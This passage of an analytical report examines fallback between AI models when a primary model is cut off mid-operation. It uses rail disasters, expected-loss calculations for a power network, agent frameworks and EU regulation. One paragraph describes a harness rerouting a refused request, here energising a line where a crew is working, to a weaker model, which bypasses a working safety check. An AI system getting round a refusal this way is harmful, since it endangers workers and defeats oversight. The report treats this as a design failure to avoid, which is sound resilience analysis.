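On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in eastern China. Yang and Cao (2012) report 40 deaths and 172 injuries. Lightning had struck a signalling cabinet beside the line and blown a fuse, according to MCLC's *Wenzhou rail disaster essay*, which an academic mailing list reposted. The signalling unit then received no new information about which sections of track were occupied. It kept using the last reading from before the fuse blew, when the track was empty, and left a signal on green. A fail-safe unit would have treated the track as occupied once the information stopped arriving.

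According to Railway Gazette's account of the official report, a station technician noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed a fourth, which was falsely green.

Other track circuits nearby had failed in the safe direction. A dispatcher told the driver of train D3115, which had 1,072 passengers, to enter the affected section and, at any red signal, to continue by sight at less than 20 km/h. The faulty circuits then stopped the train automatically. The driver couldn't immediately override the protection, and calls between driver and dispatcher failed. The dispatcher saw an empty track on the screen and sent in the next train, D301. D3115 had just begun moving slowly forward when D301 hit it at about 99 km/h.

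The restriction to 20 km/h was sensible, but it protected D3115 only from what lay ahead. The train behind was still in normal operation and relied on the detection that had failed. A stop is safe only if everyone who might run into the stopped train knows about it. Similarly, if the power-network agent pauses after step 20 and the control room isn't told, an engineer elsewhere may assume step 21 has happened and switch equipment accordingly.

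The official report, as Han (2012) quotes it, blamed serious design flaws, inadequate safety procedures and a poor emergency response. Better equipment alone would therefore not have fixed all of these problems.

### Bad Aibling: overriding a refusal that was correct

When a fault keeps a signal red, German dispatchers can let a train pass it by switching on a substitute signal, a group of white lights. On February 9, 2016, a dispatcher at Bad Aibling in Bavaria used the substitute signal twice for the same train, which then collided head-on with another on a single track. Twelve people died, according to *Maßnahmen gegen menschliche Fehler im Bahnbetrieb* ("Measures against human error in rail operation") by Grippenkoven, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues.

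The official account is *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2023), by Germany's rail accident investigators, the BEU. The dispatcher controlled three stations from one desk and had been playing a game on a phone. The two trains were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor, the next station east of Bad Aibling, but the dispatcher at first believed they would pass at Bad Aibling.

| Time | Event |
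|---|---|
| By 6:38 | The dispatcher clears the westbound train to leave Kolbermoor, then realises where the trains should pass but forgets this clearance. |
| 6:40:47 | The westbound train stops at Kolbermoor. The dispatcher's last activity in the game ends. |
| About 6:43 | The normal signal for the eastbound train won't clear. The dispatcher gives it a substitute signal, and it leaves Bad Aibling. |
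| 6:45:02 | The westbound train leaves Kolbermoor on time. |
| About 6:45 | The dispatcher gives the eastbound train a second substitute signal. |
| 6:46:20 | The dispatcher makes an emergency call, which doesn't reach the drivers. |
| About 6:47 | The trains collide. |

The signal had stayed red because the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes, was correctly protecting the line from two opposing trains. The dispatcher mistook this for a fault. The substitute signal bypassed this protection. Before showing it at the first signal, the equipment required only that the points were locked, and at the second only that a train occupied the section in front of it.

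The rules left the rest to the dispatcher, who had to confirm that the last train had cleared the line or order the driver to run on sight. The dispatcher did neither and relied on a quicker check of the desk lamps, which the rules did not permit in this situation. The lamps showed only part of the section, and the desk had no indicators for the permitted direction of travel. A 1984 instruction had called for such indicators, but on existing lines only as far as funds allowed.

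BEU found no rule telling dispatchers to first work out why a signal wouldn't clear. Their existing rules were scattered across several manuals and hard to use under time pressure. The dispatcher was busy only about half the time, so overwork was not the explanation.

The emergency call did not reach the drivers because the dispatcher chose the wrong type. The radio had one type of emergency call for train drivers and another for track workers and neighbouring dispatchers. The dispatcher had practised the right one in training, but in calm conditions. BEU concluded that the first call would have prevented the collision if it had reached the drivers.

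A harness can make the dispatcher's first mistake by treating a refusal as an outage. Suppose the primary model refuses to energise a line because a crew is working on it. If the harness then sends the same request to a weaker model, it bypasses a check that was working. Hermes Agent avoids this by showing such refusals to the user.

### When people carry what the machine carried

In all three cases, people had to supply information that the equipment had been holding. In Wales it was a list of exceptions, near Wenzhou the position of a train, and at Bad Aibling a permission already given. People had a printed list, a radio and their own memory, and two of the three groups also trusted a screen that showed out-of-date or false information. The Bad Aibling desk was incomplete rather than wrong, but a busy person can easily take the absence of a warning to mean that all is well.

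The cases differ in whether anyone knew protection was missing. The dispatchers at Wenzhou and Bad Aibling knew they were working around equipment, though one of them was wrong about why. The Welsh signallers believed normal operation had resumed, so no procedure for degraded running could have helped them.

Investigators study failures, so these cases can't show how risky degraded running is on average. Dispatchers at Bad Aibling had used the substitute signal ten other times in the three months before the collision, apparently without harm. At 10 to 12 restarts a year, the Cambrian line had probably had more than 60 before the restart that lost the restrictions. This is somewhat reassuring about any single use, but it also means that a long record of successful failovers is weak evidence that the next one will work.

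### What it costs to stop

Stopping a train avoids many dangers, but a long wait on board can create new ones. In March 2018, ice stranded several trains near Lewisham in south-east London. Some passengers eventually forced their way out and climbed down among tracks that were electrically live and open to traffic.

Frequent stops also weaken protection. Each restart on the Cambrian line left a safety check to the signallers, and RAIB criticised the railway for relying on them so often. The time between failures that affected trains was less than a third of the target. Engineers who make a system stop at the slightest doubt therefore have to consider the risk of each restart as well as the delay.

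People under pressure to resume service can also destroy evidence. After the Welsh driver's report, staff kept trains moving with spoken and written instructions while a technician tried repeated restarts. Normal service resumed at 3:50 pm, almost six hours after the fourth train had passed the crossing. By then they had deleted the database and overwritten the logs that would have confirmed the cause. Nobody had told them what to save. An operator who hurriedly restarts an agent's harness could similarly lose the only record of the agent's last command.

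At Bad Aibling, the dispatcher was under little pressure. The eastbound train was a few minutes late, and both trains were standing in stations. If the dispatcher had waited, the westbound train would have left first and the interlocking would have held the eastbound one. People may override a protection to save very little time when they are convinced it is broken.

### Which AI-run operations can stop

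Stopping is a sensible default only if the operation has a safe state, can reach it without the model it has just lost, and can stay there until the model or a person takes over. By that standard, operations that agents run, or might run, differ widely:

| Operation | Can it stop? | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Research, writing and data analysis | Almost anywhere | The harness has saved the work |
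| Repairing software before release | Almost anywhere | Nobody is using the unfinished version |
| Moving a live database to a new format | At certain points | One complete copy is still in use |
| Making payments | Between payments | No payment is half recorded |
| Running a chemical plant | After a shutdown sequence | A separate controller can carry out the sequence |
| Restoring a power network | After some steps | The restored part is stable and no equipment is overloaded |
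| Controlling a patient's breathing support | No | A clinician or another controller takes over at once |
| Fighting an intruder in a hospital's network | Often not | Doctors can work without the systems that disconnection would cut off |

Most of the agents in the experiments described earlier worked on tasks from the first two rows, where operators can stop at the first sign of trouble and lose only time. Operations in the last two rows are more like an aircraft in flight than a train, because stopping can itself harm someone.

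In the middle rows, whether stopping is safe depends on when the cut-off comes. A payment agent can stop safely between payments but not between a debit and its matching credit, just as a train is safer stopped in a station than in a tunnel. The chemical plant has a safe state, but reaching it takes action, so a harness that only stops sending commands doesn't make the plant safe.

Whether to wait also depends on how long the cut-off will last. Suppose the half-restored power network could hold for three hours before backup batteries at its substations ran down. Waiting would have been reasonable during the one-hour failure at Anthropic in September 2026, but useless after the order of June 12, which made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. The operator has to compare how long the network can hold with how long a replacement will take, and often knows only the first when the cut-off happens.

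## Stop, restrict or continue: applying the evidence to a half-finished operation

With the primary model gone after step 20, the operator of the power network can let the fallback finish the remaining twenty steps, let it take only the few steps that lead to a safe state, or stop at once. The operator can compare these choices by expected loss, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. All the numbers in the calculation are invented, because nobody has measured them for a real operation.

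### What each choice costs

Suppose the fallback makes an error at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that a run with at least one error costs 100 units. A safe state is five steps away, and waiting there costs 4 units because some homes stay dark for longer. Stopping at once costs 12, because the half-restored network is less stable than the safe state. The expected losses are

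Continue: 100 × [1 − (1 − p)^20]

Restrict: 100 × [1 − (1 − p)^5] + 4

Stop: 12

| Choice | p = 0.5% (ordinary outage) | p = 5% (cut-off on a hard input) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue for all 20 steps | 9.5 | 64 |
| Take 5 steps to a safe state, then wait | 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 | 23 + 4 = 27 |
| Stop at once | 12 | 12 |

After an ordinary outage, the short route has the lowest expected loss, and even finishing the job has a lower expected loss than stopping. If a filter cut off the primary because of a hard input, p may be much higher, as the formula for input-triggered cut-offs showed. When p is 5%, stopping has by far the lowest expected loss.

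Continuing is best if p is below about 0.28%, the five-step route is best between 0.28% and 1.65%, and stopping is best above 1.65%. If no safe state is within reach, continuing is best below 0.64% and stopping is best above it.

Some steps may be riskier than others. In the earlier example of a filter that blocks mostly hard inputs, the fallback fails 20% of the time on the first step and 0.4% of the time on each later one. The expected loss would then be 25.3 for the five-step route and 25.9 for continuing. Shortening the job barely helps because most of the risk is in the next command, so it would be better to stop until an engineer has looked at that command.

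The operator often won't know which column of the table applies. Stopping has a lower expected loss than the five-step route once the chance of a hard input is above about 27%. At even odds, an operator who can't tell the two cases apart should always stop, for a loss of 12. Knowing which case applies would reduce the average loss to 9.2, because the operator would stop only after a hard input. This is a good reason to have the harness record why it lost the model.

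The loss from stopping matters as much as p. If it were 6, stopping would be better even after an ordinary outage, and if it were 30, the five-step route would be better even after a hard input. The loss depends on how long the cut-off lasts, which the operator seldom knows, although OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* refers to a seven-day period for customers whose access the company has limited after suspicious traffic. If the customer's software doesn't identify individual users, the whole organisation can lose access.

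The operator has to run tests to estimate p. If errors are independent, about 180 error-free steps, or nine simulated takeovers of twenty steps each, would show with 95% confidence that p is below 1.65%, which makes the five-step route better than stopping. It would take about 1,100 error-free steps, or 55 takeovers, to show that p is below 0.28%, which makes continuing the best option. An operator can therefore justify the five-step route with about a sixth of the testing needed to justify continuing. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) warns that such tests estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested.

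The weakest input is probably the single loss of 100, which covers everything from a tripped breaker to the death of a repair worker. Few operators would accept a small chance of a death in exchange for a shorter blackout, even if doing so lowered the expected loss. They would forbid some actions outright, such as energising a line with a crew on it, and use expected loss to choose among the rest. The calculation also leaves out any errors the primary made in its first twenty steps, which stopping doesn't remove.

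### What agent software does today

In three agent frameworks, developers have based this choice on the type of error or the type of task. None of the frameworks compares the harm of stopping with the risk of continuing.

OpenHands' *LLM Fallback Strategy* describes an agent-building toolkit that tries the primary model first on every call. If the call fails with a temporary error, such as a timeout or a rate limit, the toolkit sends only that request to a fallback model. It returns other errors, such as a failed login, to the program without trying a fallback. Trying the primary first each time keeps the fallback's share of the work small. But if the provider's service is intermittent, the two models could alternate from one switching step to the next.

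Hermes Agent switches for longer, staying on the fallback until the user's next message and switching at most once in that time. A 404 error triggers an immediate switch, so Hermes would have switched when Fable 5 disappeared in June. Nous Research also lets operators opt out for scheduled jobs by tying a job to a particular model. If that model's service fails, the job fails too.

aidaemon, a personal agent that people reach through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, refuses to switch in one situation. While a task that involves operating a computer is under way, the program ties it to one model. If that model fails, aidaemon returns an error and does not try another. The source code gives no reason, but a plausible one is that each click depends on how the model has read the screen so far. In other tasks, the fallback answers a single call, as in OpenHands.

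Refusing to switch can leave a job such as an online order half-finished until somebody looks at it. aidaemon's code has an option that the three policies leave out, which is to keep the primary model but request shorter answers from it. The program tries this first when the account can't pay for a full-length answer, so that it doesn't fall back to a weaker model while some budget remains.

The power network needs a more detailed rule than any of these, because the best choice changes from step to step. After step 20 the safe state is five steps away, but after step 24 it might be one. Engineers could mark each step beforehand to show whether a fallback may continue, must retreat or must stop. The harness would then only have to look up the current step and the cause of the cut-off.

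### Replacing the model with fixed rules

The substitute can be a fixed rule instead of another language model. Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, built an agent with this kind of backup for nearly the same job as in the example. They tested it on simulated networks of 33, 69 and 118 nodes. At each step, software lists the possible actions, and several instances of GPT-5.4 with different roles propose plans and choose among them. A simulator tests every plan on a copy of the network before the system acts. The system carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, then plans again.

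If the model that chooses the plan gives no valid answer, a formula makes the choice:

score = a × restored load + b × critical loads restored − c × voltage violations − d × line overloads

Restored load counts more when it serves high-priority customers, and the operator sets the four weights. Another rule builds the plans if the planning model fails, so the restoration could in principle continue without any language model.

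There is no result for these rules on their own. Chowdhury and Li found no invalid answers on the 118-node network, so the backup never ran. The nearest substitute is their comparison with an ordinary search program that tried sequences of actions in the same simulator. The table gives the average restored load, weighted by priority.

| Network and number of actions allowed | Team of models | Search program | Single model |
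|---|---|---|---|
| 33 nodes, 10 actions | 2.82 | 2.73 | 2.55 |
| 33 nodes, 15 actions | 4.10 | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| 69 nodes, 10 actions | 3.20 | 3.01 | 2.38 |
| 69 nodes, 15 actions | 4.28 | 4.01 | 3.51 |
| 118 nodes, 10 actions | 3.23 | 2.47 | 2.26 |
| 118 nodes, 15 actions | 4.63 | 4.47 | 3.32 |

The search program beat a single language model in all six settings, and in five of them it came within about 6% of the team. Where a good simulator exists, a conventional program may therefore be a better standby than a weaker model. But every run started from the beginning, and the simulator had all the relevant information. It checked voltages and line loads, cancelled any action that broke a limit and restored the previous state. Real switching can't always be undone, and a search program won't avoid the line the repair crew is working on unless somebody has entered it as a limit.

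Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measured what a system that controls traffic lights at simulated intersections loses without its language model. The language model reads messages, such as the route of an approaching ambulance, and turns them into priorities for particular movements. A separate controller, a neural network trained on traffic data, sets the lights. If the language model fails, the software replaces it with a fixed rule that sets every priority to zero, and the controller continues using only queue lengths and waiting times.

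| Chance that a run has no language model | Average wait, emergency vehicles | Average wait, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 s | 77.5 s |
| 10% | 28.4 s | 76.8 s |
| 50% | 47.9 s | 76.2 s |
| 100% | 72.4 s | 74.9 s |

Without the language model, emergency vehicles waited three times as long, while the average wait for all vehicles fell slightly. A traffic manager who watched only the overall average would have concluded that losing the model had helped. The operator of any agent should therefore monitor the specific function the primary model provided. The reduced system still served emergency vehicles better than lights on a fixed timetable, which made them wait 91 seconds. But the failures lasted for whole runs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an ambulance already on its way when it loses priority.

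After a cut-off, the two obvious rules are to set the priorities to zero or to keep the last valid settings. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026) uses the second rule in a system where a language model influences how a radio transmitter divides its power. The railway accidents show how each rule can go wrong. Near Wenzhou the equipment kept an old reading that the track was clear, and in Wales a restart erased the speed restrictions. A sensible compromise is to keep restrictions and let permissions lapse. In the power network, the ban on energising the crew's line would stay in force, but permission to close breaker 14 would lapse and somebody would have to renew it.

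If engineers have written down the five-step route to the safe state, ordinary code can carry it out too. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, again an invented figure, the expected loss would be about 4.5 instead of 6.5. That figure wouldn't rise just because the next command is one that confuses language models. The code could still fail in a network state its programmers hadn't foreseen, so it should check the breaker positions before each step.

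### Limiting what the fallback may do

Some jobs can't continue without a language model, but the operator can still restrict it. For a model that controls a robot, *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* lists options including checking each command before execution, limiting how far a command may move the robot, and halting when a checker disagrees. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) compares ways of using language models in control systems. The guarantees are strongest when the model only adjusts settings of an already certified controller and weakest when it issues actions itself, as the agent in the power network does.

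After the cut-off, the fallback could start with read-only tools, which are enough to compare the breaker positions with the log. It could then follow the written route to the safe state, while any other command would need an engineer's approval. The harness has to enforce these limits by removing tools or blocking commands, because the hedge-fund experiment showed that a new instruction in the prompt is not enough.

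For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to check each proposed tool call against an approved scope, pause high-risk changes until a person approves them, and "fail closed" when the review is unavailable. Failing closed means the agent does nothing, so losing the reviewer can also stop work on the half-restored network. If the reviewer is a model from the same provider as the primary model, a single outage could remove both.

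### Going back to the primary

When the primary returns, switching back lowers the risk of the remaining steps but adds the risk of another handoff. If m steps remain, pF and pP are the error rates of the fallback and the primary, and h is the chance that a switch itself causes an error, then going back pays off if roughly

m × (pF − pP) > h

With invented values of 0.5%, 0.1% and 1%, the left side exceeds the right when three or more steps remain. If h were 4%, it would do so only with more than ten steps remaining.

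This assumes that the primary then stays available. Suppose instead that each call to it has an even chance of failing. A harness that tries the primary first on every call, as OpenHands does, would change models nine or ten times in the remaining twenty steps, if each step takes one call. With the same invented values, the chance of at least one error after the first failover would be 14.4%, compared with 9.5% if the fallback did all the remaining steps. Alternating is better only if h is below about 0.4%. Nobody has measured h for a real agent, and it probably depends on how much of each model's reasoning the other can read.

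The usual remedy is to stay on the fallback for a minimum time. After a rate limit, Hermes does not try the primary again until the time the provider has given for the limit to end. If the provider gives no time, Hermes waits a minute at first and longer after repeated failures, up to four hours. Staying on the fallback also saves money. According to Nous Research, providers charge 75–90% less for text that a model has recently processed, but after each switch they charge full price for the entire history on the next request.

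In conventional control systems, switching too quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Engineers can sometimes calculate how long each must stay active to prevent this. *Large Language Models in the Loop* reports that researchers have largely not analysed whether systems remain stable when a language model triggers the switches. Until they know, the power network's harness should change models only between steps, after the equipment has confirmed the last command.

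### Telling the operator

OpenHands and aidaemon both record which model answered, but a record alone doesn't alert anyone during the operation. Hermes notifies the user of the switch. After a rate limit, the notice also includes the approximate wait before Hermes may retry the primary model and a warning that recovery is not guaranteed.

An engineer in the control room would need a fuller notice at step 20, giving the last command, whether the equipment confirmed it, the reason for the cut-off, what the fallback may now do, and how long the network can hold. The notice should also list what is missing, such as the primary's private reasoning and possibly any change it made to the order of the steps.

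The harness also needs a default in case nobody answers. In its *10 robustness guideline*, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, tells providers of high-risk AI systems to alert the people responsible and to shut the system down automatically if they don't respond within a safe period. That is sound advice for most software, but in the power network an automatic shutdown costs 12, while the five-step route costs 6.5 after an ordinary outage. The engineers should therefore choose a default for each cause of a cut-off beforehand.

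### What EU law requires

Two EU laws bear on this choice, and neither explicitly requires anyone to test a handoff in the middle of an operation.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply, so whether they cover the agent in the example would depend on its exact role. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation, which is easier with a train than with a half-restored network.

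These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

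The Spanish guide suggests how a regulator may read Article 15. Its section on redundancy recommends recovery tools, servers in several places, and backup copies of models and data. In its example, a system that assesses complaints to the police runs in several data centres. The section does not describe a test in which one model takes over another's unfinished task.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is stricter and already applies, but only to banks, insurers and other financial firms. It would cover a bank's payment agent but not the power network. For services that support critical or important functions, firms need documented and "sufficiently tested" exit plans. They must identify alternative providers and be able to leave the current one without disrupting their business. Before signing a contract, they must also consider whether the provider would be hard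 to replace and whether they already depend on it for other critical services. This applies directly to a bank whose primary and fallback models come from the same company.

Contracts for these services must include a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running. This would help a bank whose provider ends the contract, but on June 12 Anthropic could not have kept Fable 5 running for a customer, regardless of the contract. DORA does require regulators to write testing standards that take account, where relevant, of political risks in the provider's home country.

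DORA also comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a test of the switch itself. All but the smallest firms must test their recovery plans at least once a year, including switchovers from the main systems to the backup. Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, must be able to recover every transaction in progress when a disruption occurs. Other firms must check and reconcile their data after an incident. Firms following these rules would find a payment that went out twice, but the rules cover records and equipment, not whether a second model makes good decisions when it takes over mid-task. A bank could arguably pass its yearly test by switching providers when no payment is under way.
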